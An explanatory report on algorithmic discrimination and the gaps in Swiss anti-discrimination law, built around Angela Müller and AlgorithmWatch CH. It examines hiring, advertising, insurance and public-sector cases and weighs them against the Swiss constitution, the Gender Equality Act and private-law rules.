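# Angela Müller and AlgorithmWatch CH on algorithmic discrimination and the gaps in Swiss anti-discrimination law

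## Who is Angela Müller, and what does she mean by algorithmic discrimination?

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when the design, data or use of an algorithmic system leads to people being treated worse, without justification, because of a protected characteristic such as sex, origin or age. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, lenders to judge whether a customer will repay, and public authorities to select welfare claims for fraud checks. Angela Müller is the executive director of AlgorithmWatch CH, a non-profit that campaigns in Switzerland for stronger legal protection against algorithmic discrimination. She and the organisation mainly object that Swiss anti-discrimination law binds the state but largely does not bind private companies.

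Müller's profile page at AlgorithmWatch CH, *Dr. Angela Müller (she/her)*, lists a master's degree in political philosophy and ethics and a doctorate in law from the University of Zurich, where she worked on international human rights law. She has been at AlgorithmWatch CH since 2021, a year after it was founded, and still does postdoctoral research at the university. AlgorithmWatch CH, which has a sister organisation in Berlin, runs journalistic investigations and academic research and uses the results to lobby politicians.

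She and AlgorithmWatch CH have set out their views in several texts, nearly all in German. The most detailed is AlgorithmWatch CH's *Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung* (2023) ("Protection against algorithmic discrimination"), an unsigned position paper published that September. Müller gives her own views in an interview with Knobel (2024), *«Es geht nicht darum, Technologie zu verteufeln»* ("It is not about demonising technology"), published in "Frauenfragen", the journal of the Federal Commission for Women's Issues. In November 2024, she and her colleague Estelle Pannatier signed a broader paper, AlgorithmWatch CH's *Welche KI wollen wir?* (2024) ("Which AI do we want?").

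In 2026 she has focused more on the companies behind the technology. She discussed their market power and their power over opinion with Heimann in *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»* ("AI is not an unstoppable force of nature"), published in June. In Steiger and Von Gunten's September podcast, *DAT419 KI*, she said that this concentration of power frightens her more than the technology, which she finds rather fascinating.

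### The basic terms

Müller explained the word "algorithm" to Knobel using a recipe in which the cook adds spaghetti when the water boils. The data are the ingredients, and the output is a text, image, forecast, recommendation or decision. An algorithmic system is software that makes forecasts, recommendations or decisions about people, or generates content that affects such decisions. It need not use machine learning. A simple table of points can disadvantage people just as a neural network can, and Müller and Pannatier want lawmakers to focus where possible on a system's effects rather than on a technical definition of AI.

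A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. The Swiss Federal Constitution names origin, race, sex, age, language, social position, way of life, disability, and religious, philosophical or political convictions, and the list is deliberately open-ended. Unequal treatment based on such a trait is lawful if it rests on an objective reason and is proportionate, according to the constitutional test described in a white paper from the universities of Zurich and Basel (ITSL, 2024). For example, an airline may turn down a pilot who cannot see well enough to fly. Discrimination in the legal sense is always a wrong, whereas "bias", the term computer scientists often use instead, can mean any systematic skew in data or results, harmful or not.

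Discrimination is direct when a rule itself refers to a protected characteristic, for example when a program deducts points from every woman. It is indirect when a rule looks neutral but puts a protected group at a marked disadvantage without good reason. Intersectional discrimination arises from a combination of characteristics, such as sex and origin. Müller's example is face recognition, where developers have trained many systems mostly on the faces of white men, so the systems recognise women and people of colour less well. A check of sex alone or skin colour alone can understate how badly such a system serves women of colour.

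### Four causes, and an invented example

AlgorithmWatch CH starts from the claim that algorithmic systems are neither neutral nor objective, and looks for the causes of discrimination in the data, the model, the purpose and the use. An invented example, figures included, helps to distinguish these causes. One hundred women and one hundred men apply to be team leaders at a logistics firm, and the same number in each group would do the job well. The firm buys software that scores their CVs.

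**Data.** According to the paper, data never reproduce reality exactly. Some groups are overrepresented and others underrepresented, and because all data come from the past, a forecast based on them assumes that the future will resemble the past. People also decide what to collect, how to clean and label it, and how much to spend on making it representative. In the example, the vendor trains the software on the CVs of the firm's 100 current team leaders, 80 of whom are men. The vendor has deleted the field for sex, but many of the 80 men mention a football club, so the software gives ten points for mentioning one. Among the applicants, 60 men and ten women do so. Mentioning a football club has become a proxy variable, which is seemingly neutral data that stands in for a protected characteristic.

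A **model** covers only part of reality, and somebody has to choose which part. To select "suitable" applicants automatically, the developers must first define what makes a person suitable, and their assumptions become part of the system. Here they decide that a good team leader has worked full-time for five years without a break, and they award another ten points for it. Eighty of the men meet this criterion but only 40 of the women, because more women than men have taken time off or worked part-time to look after children. The software shortlists everyone with 20 points.

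| Invented figures | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Football club on the CV | 10 | 60 |
| Five unbroken years of full-time work | 40 | 80 |
| Both, and so on the shortlist | 4 | 48 |

A man's chance of reaching the shortlist is twelve times a woman's, although sex appears nowhere in the program. Better data would remove only part of the gap. If the vendor stopped considering football and shortlisted everyone with an unbroken work record, 80 men and 40 women would pass, still two to one. The remaining gap may be indirect discrimination, depending on the reason for it. The firm could try to show that the job requires an unbroken work record, which would be easier than showing that it requires football.

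People decide which problem a system should solve and what counts as success. AlgorithmWatch CH warns that discrimination can follow if they aim for lower costs and greater efficiency but leave out equal treatment. The firm's managers wanted to read about 50 CVs instead of 200. The software works very well by that measure, and nobody has a reason to compare the 4 with the 48.

The last cause, how people use the system, has least to do with technology. The vendor sold the score as advice, and a recruiter makes the final decision. In the first round she reads all 200 files and moves 20 women up to the interview list. By the third round, with a similar field of applicants, she opens only the 52 files with a green mark. Nobody reads the other 148, 96 of which are from women. This is automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a system's output. Müller told Knobel that when the screen shows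 green or red, most people will decide accordingly, so a system meant only to forecast in fact makes the decision. Because the human then supervises only on paper, the position paper calls for training and for procedures that lead users to question the output.

Even a faultless system can lead to discrimination through the way it is used. The paper gives the hypothetical example of face recognition that works very well for everybody, but that the police use mainly to stop people of colour. No test of the software would reveal this problem, which is why Müller and Pannatier hold that technical measures alone cannot prevent discrimination. According to the paper, the danger is greatest where one side already has power over the other, as an employer has over an applicant or a border authority over a refugee, because the stronger side chooses the system and the weaker side often does not know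 that it exists.

### What sets it apart from ordinary discrimination

The position paper also lists features that, it says, make algorithmic discrimination a distinct problem. One is that the people affected can hardly see it. A woman rejected by the logistics firm does not know that software scored her, and she cannot see the other 95 rejection letters. The recruiter may not notice the discrimination either, because she sees a list of strong candidates but not the applications ranked below them.

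Scale is another, because a flaw in the system affects everyone who passes through it, in the same direction every time, and that can be a very large number of people. Feedback loops can then make the pattern stronger. The paper's example is predictive policing, software that forecasts where crimes will happen. It sends more patrols to certain districts, the patrols discover more crimes there than elsewhere, and the new records appear to confirm the forecast. The hiring firm has a slower loop of the same kind. Suppose it hires ten people from each shortlist, nine men and one woman, and the vendor adds them to the training data. After five rounds, if nobody leaves, men make up 125 of 150 team leaders. Their share has risen from 80 to 83 percent, which slightly strengthens the link between being a man and being a team leader in the training data.

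Deleting a sensitive field, such as age, doesn't reliably prevent discrimination, because other variables can serve as proxies for it. A program can infer from thirty years of work experience that an applicant is at least in her mid-forties, and a postcode often allows a guess at income or a migration background. In *How and why algorithms discriminate*, an explainer for the organisation, Pannatier and Daviet describe how a hiring system that never asks for age could still exclude older people by counting their years of employment.

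Systems that search for patterns on their own may also sort people by traits that legislators did not anticipate. The paper mentions video analysis that scores eye movements or gestures and so produces different results for people with disabilities. Those traits are linked to a protected one, but others may not be. A person who gets a lower score because of a pattern that has no name will find it hard to say which group she belongs to. When several characteristics act together, it is also hard to tell how much each contributed.

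Proxies and hidden reasons for rejection are older than software. A recruiter can guess age from a graduation date or origin from a surname, and applicants have seldom learned the true reason for a rejection. The combination of these problems with scale seems new. One vendor's choice about how to treat football or full-time work can decide thousands of applications before anyone has looked at the result. The paper also argues that more cases of discrimination can arise as more algorithms are used. That is true, but the argument leaves out the prejudiced human decisions that the software replaces.

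### Are humans any better?

Knobel asked Müller whether algorithms might decide better and more reliably than people, who also have blind spots and prejudices. Müller acknowledged that humans sometimes discriminate and that systems do not always do so, but she pointed to differences between a judge and a machine. A judge may be biased and inconsistent, but she decides one case or a few in a day, while a system can decide very many in a short time. A judge's ruling is on record under her name and the convicted person can appeal, whereas someone assessed by an opaque system often does not know that an algorithm was involved or how it reached its result. A defendant can also argue her case before a human being, but not with a finished forecast on a screen. Müller concluded, in translation: "It is always also about the process behind it, which must be legitimate."

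How much of this survives if an independent body audits the system and those affected can appeal?

Scale is still a strong reason to audit a system, but a weaker reason to prefer human recruiters. Fifty recruiters together make as many decisions as one program, but their prejudices vary. A woman rejected by one recruiter may meet a fairer one at the next firm, whereas if ten firms buy the same software, it applies the same rule to her ten times. But an auditor can find the gap between 4 and 48 in an afternoon, and one correction then helps every later applicant, which no single correction could do with fifty recruiters.

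An audit and a right of appeal can largely make responsibility traceable, provided that the firm tells applicants about the software, keeps the scores and names someone who answers for them. Müller's example of a human decision-maker is a judge, which also makes human decisions look more accountable than they usually are in hiring, because courts give written reasons and recruiters rarely do. An employer with a well-kept log of scores might be easier to hold to account than one who relied on a hunch. But a log is only useful if the system behaves consistently, and some systems do not. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports on tests of two recruitment products, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. Both gave different match scores to identical submissions, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection.

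The argument for letting people make their case is strongest where the state decides. A person facing prison or the loss of a benefit has a claim to a hearing before the decision, and an appeal afterwards is not quite the same. The argument is weaker in hiring, because human recruiters also reject applicants on paper without a hearing. An appeal also does little good if the person handling it looks at the red mark and agrees with it, which is another case of automation bias.

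So Müller's answer works well against opaque systems that nobody checks, especially when courts and authorities use them. It does not show that people discriminate less than software does, and she does not claim that. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of a survey by Alessandro Fabris and colleagues, it is still an open question whether, and in which forms, algorithmic hiring can be less biased than low-tech alternatives.

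Müller thinks that algorithms can make society fairer, provided people make fairness an explicit goal of the system. She mentioned to Knobel a program that assigns pupils to school classes so as to mix children from different social backgrounds. She added that software is good at recognising patterns and can recognise patterns of discrimination too. The position paper sets the same condition. For the logistics firm, this would mean telling the vendor at the outset that suitable women and suitable men must have the same chance of an interview, testing the shortlist against that aim, and no longer counting football. Somebody would still have to decide who counts as suitable, and the example of five years of full-time work shows how much depends on that decision.

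## What do cases from hiring, credit, insurance and public services show?

### Job advertisements

An online platform can exclude people before they can apply, by never showing them the job advertisement. AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin sister organisation of AlgorithmWatch CH, tested this on Facebook and Google with advertisements for machine learning developers, truck drivers, hairdressers, childcare workers, legal counsels and nurses. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*, the advertisements ran in Germany, Poland, France, Spain and Switzerland and linked to real vacancies on the job portal Indeed. Each used the masculine form of the job title and a picture related to the job. The testers targeted the advertisements only by geographical area, which is compulsory.

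They did not expect as many women as men to see each advertisement, but they did expect all the advertisements to reach roughly the same audience. In Germany, Facebook showed the one for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women. It showed the one for childcare workers, which ran at the same time, to 6,456 women and 258 men. Women were therefore 7 percent of the viewers in one case and 96 percent in the other. (An article on the Swiss website ellexx, ellexx's *Wenn Algorithmen rekrutieren* ("When algorithms recruit"), wrongly turns this into 96 percent of all women seeing the childcare advertisement.)

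The skew arises because advertisers bid for each user's attention and the platform steers their bids towards the users it predicts are most likely to click. Piotr Sapiezynski, who co-wrote a similar US study in 2019, told AlgorithmWatch that the split between men and women hardly changes while an advertisement runs. Facebook therefore probably predicts clicks in advance from reactions to similar advertisements. In a further test in France, the team varied the text and picture of a truck-driver advertisement, using the feminine job title in one version and a photo of cosmetics in another. The picture had the most influence on who saw the advertisement, so rewriting only the job title may make little difference.

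The differences on Google were smaller and followed no consistent pattern, though the bidding rules differed too much for a direct comparison. Journalismfund.eu, which supported the investigation, reports that the Facebook pattern appeared in all five countries, including Switzerland. The Spanish data must be limited, because Facebook suspended every ad there after a few hours.

Ads for truck-driving jobs may reach fewer women because fewer women have a truck licence or want to drive a truck. To control for qualifications, researchers at the University of Southern California advertised pairs of jobs with identical requirements, such as delivering pizza for Domino's, where more of the drivers are men, and groceries for Instacart. Facebook still showed the paired ads to different proportions of women and men, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding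 women from seeing jobs* (2021). A Facebook spokesperson told The Intercept (2021) that the system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most, and that the company had taken "meaningful steps" against discrimination. The researchers found no systemic gender bias on LinkedIn, which suggests that a platform can avoid the skew.

Neither company explained itself to AlgorithmWatch. Google suspended AlgorithmWatch's advertising account, and Facebook asked for all of the organization's findings and the names of the journalists involved. Müller told ellexx that AlgorithmWatch had repeatedly faced pressure to abandon research projects. She asked what it means for a society if much of its recruitment runs through platforms and outsiders aren't allowed to know how they work.

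### CV screening

Amazon's recruiting tool is the best-known case. According to the press reports that AlgorithmWatch CH cites, Amazon developed the software to make hiring more efficient, but it filtered out women's CVs during the test phase. *Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung*, a legal opinion by Braun Binder, Thouvenin and colleagues (2025) for the federal commissions on women's issues and against racism (it shares its main title with the position paper), traces such flaws to training data in which men predominate, as at the invented logistics firm. Amazon's attempts to fix the problem failed. Amazon said it ended the project before anyone used the software, as AlgorithmWatch CH's *Project "FINDHR"* (2022) notes. The case is good evidence that such a flaw can be hard to remove, but it provides no count of rejected women.

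Swissinfo's *AI-driven discrimination* wrongly reports that AI tools for screening applications favour men in 85 percent of cases and women in only 11 percent. The numbers come from Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), which reports race and sex separately. The 85 percent is the share of tests in which White-associated names came out ahead of Black-associated names. Men came out ahead of women in 52 percent of the tests. The figures are easy to confuse because the abstract gives the one for White names and the one for female names in the same sentence.

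Wilson and Caliskan took 554 real CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They gave each CV the surname Williams and a first name that Americans associate with Black or White men or women. Three language models turned the texts into lists of numbers, and the researchers selected the tenth of the CVs that came closest to each job description. For each of the 27 combinations of model and occupation, they tested whether one group appeared in this top tenth significantly more often than another.

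| Names compared | First group ahead | Second group ahead | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White male and Black male | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White male and White female | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White and Black, equally common names | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |

The third and fourth rows are an example of intersectional discrimination. Among White names, women did slightly better than men, while Black men lost to White men in every test. In the main tests, the White names were about five and a half times as common in written text as the names of Black men, roughly in line with the US population. When the researchers chose equally common names, the result reversed (last row), so some of the apparent racial preference may be a preference for common names. Such a preference could still disadvantage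 applicants with rare foreign names, but the study did not test names typical of immigrants in Switzerland.

Newer tests of language models no longer show a general preference for men. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares thirteen models, of which only GPT-3.5-turbo, an old one, favoured men. Its answer was yes 1.9 percentage points more often for male candidates than for female ones. Two models showed no gap, and the other ten favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by as much as 5.8 points. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models gave lower scores to CVs with names than to identical CVs without them, while others gave higher scores. Many models still treat candidates differently according to their names, and an employer can't know in which direction without testing the particular product.

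A recruiter who reviews an AI system's recommendations may not correct the error. In an experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people chose candidates using simulated AI systems whose racial bias the researchers had set. Participants showed little bias when they chose without recommendations, but they copied the system's bias when they received them. This directly supports Müller's warning about people who follow the green and red marks on a screen.

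### What FINDHR found and built

The FINDHR project ("Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation") ran from November 2022 to January 2026 with EU and Swiss funding. AlgorithmWatch CH worked on it with universities, companies and other organisations, and the partners published their main results in 2025. They spoke to people from underrepresented groups in Albania, Bulgaria, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Serbia. WIDE+, a feminist network that took part in the project, puts their number at 167 in *New publication 'Participatory Action Research in Europe around Algorithmic Tools'*.

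Many of the interviewees had received only automated rejections, often outside working hours, and doubted that a human had read their application. Some had changed their names to sound "more Western", retouched their photos to look older or younger, or left out experience to avoid seeming too old. AlgorithmWatch CH concludes in *Discrimination through AI hiring tools* that discrimination in automated hiring is a "lived reality" for many people. The interviews are convincing evidence of what people go through and how they adapt, but weaker evidence of the cause, because an automatic email sent at midnight may deliver a decision that a recruiter made in the afternoon.

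The project's practical output is more substantial and includes a guide for developers, a framework for audits, a protocol for monitoring systems already in use, and a software package for checking and correcting rankings. For testing, the team made artificial CVs modelled on 1,100 real ones that volunteers donated. The job platform InfoJobs tried some of the methods, including one that reorders candidates to make a ranking fairer. WIDE+'s *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* (2025) calls the results "highly encouraging" and describes strong interest among sales teams and large clients. This is InfoJobs' own account, and clients' interest does not show that the methods improved who gets hired.

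### Credit and car insurance

The texts from the Swiss debate mostly describe a risk of discrimination in credit. AlgorithmWatch CH's *Report algorithmic discrimination!* points out that asking to pay an online shop in instalments usually triggers an automatic credit check. Pannatier and Daviet take their example from Germany, where the credit agency Schufa calculates scores that banks use to decide on loans. The European Court of Justice ruled against Schufa because EU data protection law restricts purely automated decisions with legal consequences. The ruling did not establish that the scores disadvantage a protected group. The 2025 legal opinion gives a hypothetical example of a credit algorithm that uses the applicant's place of residence. None of these examples includes measurements of how a Swiss lender treats different groups.

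For car insurance, by contrast, the comparison website Comparis has measured the prices. In June 2024 it collected 85,483 online quotes from Swiss insurers for male drivers of nine nationalities, aged 20 or 42. All had clean records, and the foreigners held permanent residence permits. In Comparis' *Junge Ausländer zahlen bis zu 74 Prozent mehr für die Autoversicherung* (2024) ("Young foreigners pay up to 74 percent more for car insurance"), the largest gap is for a 20-year-old Kosovar in Basel with a Mercedes GLC, who pays on average 74.4 percent more than a Swiss driver of the same age. A German pays 1 percent more for the same car. For experienced drivers, the largest surcharge is 54.8 percent, again for a Kosovar. An earlier analysis, Comparis' *Autoversicherung* (2021), found average surcharges of up to 61 percent.

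Some extras in the policies differed, but hardly enough to explain such gaps. Insurers do not hide the practice. Büchel, in an article for the insurer Helvetia, lists nationality, sex, place of residence and engine power among the factors in its statistical models. The protected characteristic, or something very close to it, is therefore used directly in the calculation, without the need for a proxy variable. According to Comparis, the Federal Council does not regard this as discrimination, since the tariffs are based on statistics, not prejudice. Comparis compared prices, not claims, so its figures cannot show whether young Kosovars cause 74 percent more damage. Even if they did as a group, a driver who has never had an accident would pay more because of his compatriots' accidents.

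Ursula Schneider Schüttel, president of the Federal Commission against Racism, said at a conference in Bern that some Swiss car insurers use AI-based models and that young men without a typically Swiss surname pay more. Swissinfo quotes her but gives no data. Comparis varied nationality but not surname, so its analysis does not confirm her claim. Requesting quotes for two otherwise identical Swiss citizens, one called Müller and the other Krasniqi, would be a fairly easy test.

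*Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (Fabris, Mishler and colleagues, 2021) collected quotes in a similar way and found that birthplace and sex have a direct and sizeable effect on the price. This makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that origin affects prices in Switzerland too, beyond the effect of nationality.

### Benefits, job centres, prisons and schools

The worst documented harm comes from the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. The tax authorities used a self-learning algorithm to build risk profiles and punished families on mere suspicion of fraud. They wrongly told tens of thousands of families, many of them poor or from ethnic minorities, to pay back years of benefits. The debts pushed most of these families into poverty, and more than a thousand children ended up in foster care. The affair came to light in 2019, and the Dutch data protection authority later found the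 data processing discriminatory. Much of the harm came from how officials used the system, because they demanded money from families the software had only flagged as suspicious.

Rotterdam's welfare system scored people on their risk of fraud. Investigations found that the score rose for parents, women, young people, those who did not speak fluent Dutch and those who had trouble finding work. Single mothers could meet several of these criteria at once, and the system rated them as especially high risks.

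Austria's public employment service used a model to estimate an unemployed person's chances of finding work. *Können Algorithmen diskriminieren?* ("Can algorithms discriminate?", Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann 2019) describes how it sorted people into three groups. The model deducted points for care duties, but only from women. AlgorithmWatch CH suspects that the deduction came from past data, because women do most of the caring and having children affects men's careers less. If so, it may have been statistically accurate, as insurers say their surcharges are. The organisation objects that a model which builds the past into decisions about the future creates new injustice. How much harm a lower score does depends on how the job centre responds. It could give a mother with poor prospects more help or less, and only less help would make her prospects worse.

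The Swiss example in the position paper is FOTRES, a tool for assessing the risk that offenders will commit further crimes. The paper compares it with COMPAS, a US system with a similar purpose. A journalistic investigation found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black people as potential reoffenders twice as often as others. The paper says only that FOTRES is less well tested scientifically, according to a study. That is a serious criticism of a tool that can affect a person's liberty, but it is not evidence of discrimination. To find out whether FOTRES discriminates, researchers would have to compare its errors across groups, as the investigators did with COMPAS.

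Schools provide examples of both kinds. When Britain cancelled exams because of the pandemic, the government had an algorithm calculate the results, partly from each school's past performance, which it used as a clue to a pupil's ability. Many very good pupils at weaker schools got grades that were too low, while average pupils at better schools, especially private ones, tended to gain. In Uster, a town near Zurich, an algorithm for putting together school classes takes social background into account in order to balance it, the social mixing that Müller described to Knobel. Comparing the make-up of the classes before and after is an easy way to check whether it succeeds.

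### How much of the evidence is Swiss?

The position paper gives about fourteen examples, nearly all from the Netherlands, Britain, Austria and the United States. FOTRES is the only Swiss system among them, and most of the systems date from before 2021. The foreign cases show that algorithmic discrimination can happen in well-run states and large companies. Nothing about Switzerland makes it immune, but the cases don't show how often such discrimination happens there.

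The best Swiss measurements are the Comparis quotes and the Swiss part of the Facebook experiment. The Comparis data are stronger because they are recent and cover many insurers, but they concern an open pricing rule, not a hidden flaw in a learning system. On hiring, Müller told ellexx that Swiss employers increasingly use automated tools, often without applicants knowing. Her observation is informed by her work on the subject, but it comes without figures. Braun Binder and colleagues write that Switzerland is only beginning to deal with algorithmic discrimination, that the first studies date from 2019, and that the discussion has so far been mainly among academics.

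AlgorithmWatch CH has tried to fill the gap itself with an online form, published on 6 June 2025, where people can report suspected cases. The Berlin organisation had launched its own form a few weeks earlier, as announced in AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic discrimination* (2025). People describe what happened, anonymously if they wish, and can attach letters, screenshots or a recording. The sample report concerns an insurance quote that is higher than an acquaintance's. AlgorithmWatch CH promises to investigate and to use the reports in its lobbying, but it does not offer legal advice. The form's page gives no number of reports and no results.

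Even a large number of reports would be weak evidence of how common the problem is. People can only report what they notice, and they can compare an insurance quote with a friend's more easily than they can compare a job rejection. The form will therefore probably attract more complaints about prices than about hiring, whichever is the bigger problem. Braun Binder made the related point to Swissinfo that one can tell whether discrimination is systematic only when it affects many people.

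Estimating the scale requires knowing how many systems are in use, how many people they assess and how the results differ between groups. Switzerland has no comprehensive public register that would show even the number of systems, and AlgorithmWatch CH admits that the public can only speculate about where, by whom and for what purpose they are used. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that there are few, and no evidence that there are many. With a register, researchers would know which systems to examine, but they would still need the results for each group or the freedom to test a system from outside, as Comparis did with its 85,483 quotes.

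## What does Swiss law forbid, and whom does it leave unprotected?

In Switzerland, whether it is illegal to use software that treats one group worse than others depends mainly on who uses it.

### The constitution binds the state

Article 8(2) of the Federal Constitution forbids discrimination by federal, cantonal and local authorities, and by private bodies that carry out state tasks. Its list of characteristics, which includes origin, sex, disability and political convictions, begins with "in particular", so courts can add others. The article does not bind an ordinary bank, insurer or employer.

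Article 35(3) requires the authorities to ensure that fundamental rights also take effect between private parties, where the rights are suited to it. AlgorithmWatch CH infers that the state has a duty to prevent discrimination by companies. But this duty falls on parliament, the government and the courts, so a rejected applicant can't sue an employer for breaching it. Within Article 8, only the right of women and men to equal pay for work of equal value applies directly between private parties.

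The organisation's position paper also defines discrimination as unequal treatment because of a protected characteristic without an objective reason, and presents this as a quotation from Article 8(2). The article contains no such definition and says only that nobody may be discriminated against, followed by a list of grounds. The definition comes from case law, and the courts' version is different. Braun Binder and colleagues explain in the 2025 legal opinion that the Federal Supreme Court requires the treatment to degrade or exclude a person because it is tied to a trait the person cannot give up, or can give up only with difficulty. The state can justify such treatment only if it pursues a legitimate aim by suitable, necessary and reasonable means.

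The paper's formula is therefore too generous to claimants in one respect, because a slightly lower score for older people might satisfy it without amounting to exclusion. It is also too strict on them, because an authority cannot defend itself with just any objective reason.

### A patchwork for private parties

Swiss private law has no general ban on discrimination, so people who want to challenge a company for discriminating against them have to find a rule that covers both the characteristic involved and the situation.

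| Rule | Whom it binds | What it offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Equality Act | All employers | Ban on direct and indirect sex discrimination at work | Other characteristics, and life outside work |
| Disability Discrimination Act | Mainly public bodies, but also private firms that serve the public | Ban on disadvantages because of disability | Jobs at private firms, and disadvantages that are not especially blatant |
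| Code of Obligations, Articles 328 and 336 | Employers | Duty to protect employees' personality, compensation for abusive dismissal | Customers, and perhaps job applicants |
| Civil Code, Article 28 | Everyone | Claims against infringements of personality | Probably indirect discrimination |
| Criminal Code, Article 261bis | Everyone | Punishment for refusing a public service because of race, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation | Sex, age and disability |
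| Data Protection Act, Articles 21 and 25 | Private parties and federal bodies | Information about fully automated decisions, and human review | Partly automated decisions, and cantonal authorities |

The **Gender Equality Act** gives the best protection. It does not distinguish between human and machine decisions, and an employer who relies on software remains responsible for the result. At the invented logistics firm, the points for football clubs could count as direct discrimination, which an employer can justify only if a person's sex is essential to the job. The points for five unbroken years of full-time work would be indirect discrimination unless the firm had an objective reason for them. The Federal Council gave a similar example when it presented the bill in 1993, citing benefits that depend on full-time employment.

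The Act also eases the burden of proof, so an employee only has to make discrimination plausible, and the employer must then disprove it. Braun Binder and colleagues consider this especially helpful against algorithms, because a systematic difference in results can be enough to make the employer explain it. They mistakenly give hiring as an example. Article 6 eases the burden for the allocation of tasks, working conditions, pay, training, promotion and dismissal, but not for hiring. If software rejects a woman's job application, she must therefore prove her case in full. She can demand written reasons under Article 8, but an employer who doesn't understand the software's score may not be able to give useful ones.

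Employees who face discrimination over origin, religion or age have to rely on the employer's general duty of care in Article 328 of the Code of Obligations. In 2005, a labour court in Lausanne found discrimination when an employer refused to hire someone because of their dark skin. A Zurich court did the same in 2006 when a cleaning firm would not hire people from the Balkans. Yet scholars disagree about whether Article 328 protects applicants, who do not have a contract yet. The Federal Supreme Court applied it to them in 2008 without giving detailed reasons. So far the court has used the article only for arbitrary treatment of individuals or small groups, so it may not cover software that marks down a whole category of people.

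Under Article 336 of the Code of Obligations, employees can also defend themselves against abusive dismissal, for example for racist motives or because of their religion. The dismissal remains valid, but they receive compensation. The full opinion cites this article correctly, but the official summary by the federal commissions EKF and EKR, *Zusammenfassung Rechtsgutachten «Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung»*, mistakenly cites Article 366, which deals with contractors who fall behind with their work.

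**Article 28 of the Civil Code** has the widest reach. It lets anyone sue over an infringement of their personality, meaning the rights inseparable from them as an individual. Several scholars argue that discrimination always infringes personality, because sex, origin or religion is an essential part of who someone is. Braun Binder and colleagues agree and know of no author who expressly disagrees, but the Federal Supreme Court has not adopted this view. If it did, Article 28 would amount to a general ban on direct discrimination by private parties. Organisations could then bring group actions under Article 89 of the Civil Procedure Code to stop the discrimination or have a court declare it unlawful, but not to obtain damages.

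Article 2 of the Civil Code, which forbids the abuse of rights, might help against deliberate discrimination. The opinion gives the example of higher motor liability premiums for people of a certain origin. The surcharges that Comparis measured seem similar, since insurers knowingly use nationality in their tariffs. But an insurer would answer that it is pricing risk, not abusing its freedom of contract, and the opinion cites no court ruling on this.

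The **Criminal Code** applies when someone refuses a service meant for the general public, including when an algorithmic system makes the decision. But it requires intent, and charging someone a higher price may not count as a refusal.

The **Data Protection Act** helps people discover discrimination but does little to prohibit it. Anyone who faces a fully automated decision with legal consequences or a serious effect has a right to know that it was automated, to comment on it and to ask for a human review. On request, the company must also explain the logic behind the decision. These rights don't apply if a human makes the final decision, although most scholars say that person must have the knowledge and authority to change the result. In the third round at the logistics firm, the recruiter left 148 files unopened. Those applicants could argue that the software alone had rejected them, while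 the firm would reply that the recruiter was free to open any file.

The Act also requires an impact assessment before any high-risk data processing, and this duty does cover software that only advises. But companies carry out the assessment themselves and need not repeat it unless something important changes. If a system keeps learning, they may miss a disadvantage that develops after its launch. Data protection law generally allows private companies to process data on origin or religion to test a system for discrimination, but federal authorities need a statutory basis to do so.

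### Three deficits and a second opinion

AlgorithmWatch CH identified three deficits in Swiss law in 2023. There is no general ban on discrimination by private parties, the existing rules do not suit features of algorithmic discrimination such as its use of proxies and its scale, and people can rarely enforce their rights. The 2025 legal opinion also concludes that protection is inadequate overall, but its reasoning differs on several points.

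In their opinion, Braun Binder and colleagues confirm that there is no general ban, though courts could derive one from Article 28. The position paper does not discuss this possibility, but that makes little practical difference for now, because they doubt that the Federal Supreme Court will take a step that properly belongs to parliament. They also stress that the law protects people just as poorly from discrimination by humans. A landlord who turns down a family because of its surname benefits from the same weak rules as a landlord who uses software. This supports Müller's complaint about companies, but it makes algorithms look less like the cause of the problem.

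The disagreement over proxies is more substantial. AlgorithmWatch CH wants the law to cover more characteristics, so that it also catches proxies such as postcodes. According to the opinion, the law already covers the use of such proxies as direct discrimination. Someone who loses points for a postcode that represents her origin is worse off because of her origin, and it can't matter that the software used the postcode instead. Otherwise a company could evade any ban by choosing a suitable proxy.

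This reading is persuasive, and it matters in practice because several of the private-law rules probably cover only direct discrimination. But the line between direct and indirect discrimination is hard to draw. If 90 percent of the people in a district have roots in Kosovo, its postcode indicates origin rather well. At 30 percent, the deduction affects mostly other people, and a court might see indirect discrimination, a neutral rule that weighs more heavily on one group. Braun Binder and colleagues leave open what proof a court should demand, though they expect it to ask for statistics. Tests with artificial applications could provide them.

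Some disadvantages fall outside both categories. AlgorithmWatch CH also wants to protect people whom a system sorts by a pattern that corresponds to no recognised group. According to the opinion, software can find correlations unrelated to any protected characteristic. A person may be treated unjustly because of their eye movements, but under current law this is discrimination only if the pattern of movements is a proxy for a characteristic such as disability.

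The second deficit concerns public authorities as well as companies. The opinion questions whether the existing rules are good enough even against the state. The Federal Supreme Court has found indirect discrimination only in cases about sex, chiefly over low pay in occupations where most workers are women. It remains unsettled whether the concept also applies to origin or age. The treatment of intersectional discrimination is also unsettled, because courts examine each characteristic separately. Suppose an authority hires ten women with Swiss parents and ten men with foreign parents, and rejects every woman with foreign parents. A check by sex would find ten women among the recruits, and a check by origin would find ten people from immigrant families, so neither would reveal that women with foreign parents had been excluded.

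The opinion fully supports the claim about the third deficit. Victims seldom use the rights they have, since a lawsuit takes time and money, and courts interpret some of the rules narrowly. Braun Binder told Swissinfo, "There is no legal vacuum, but protection is fragmented."

### One postcode, three decisions

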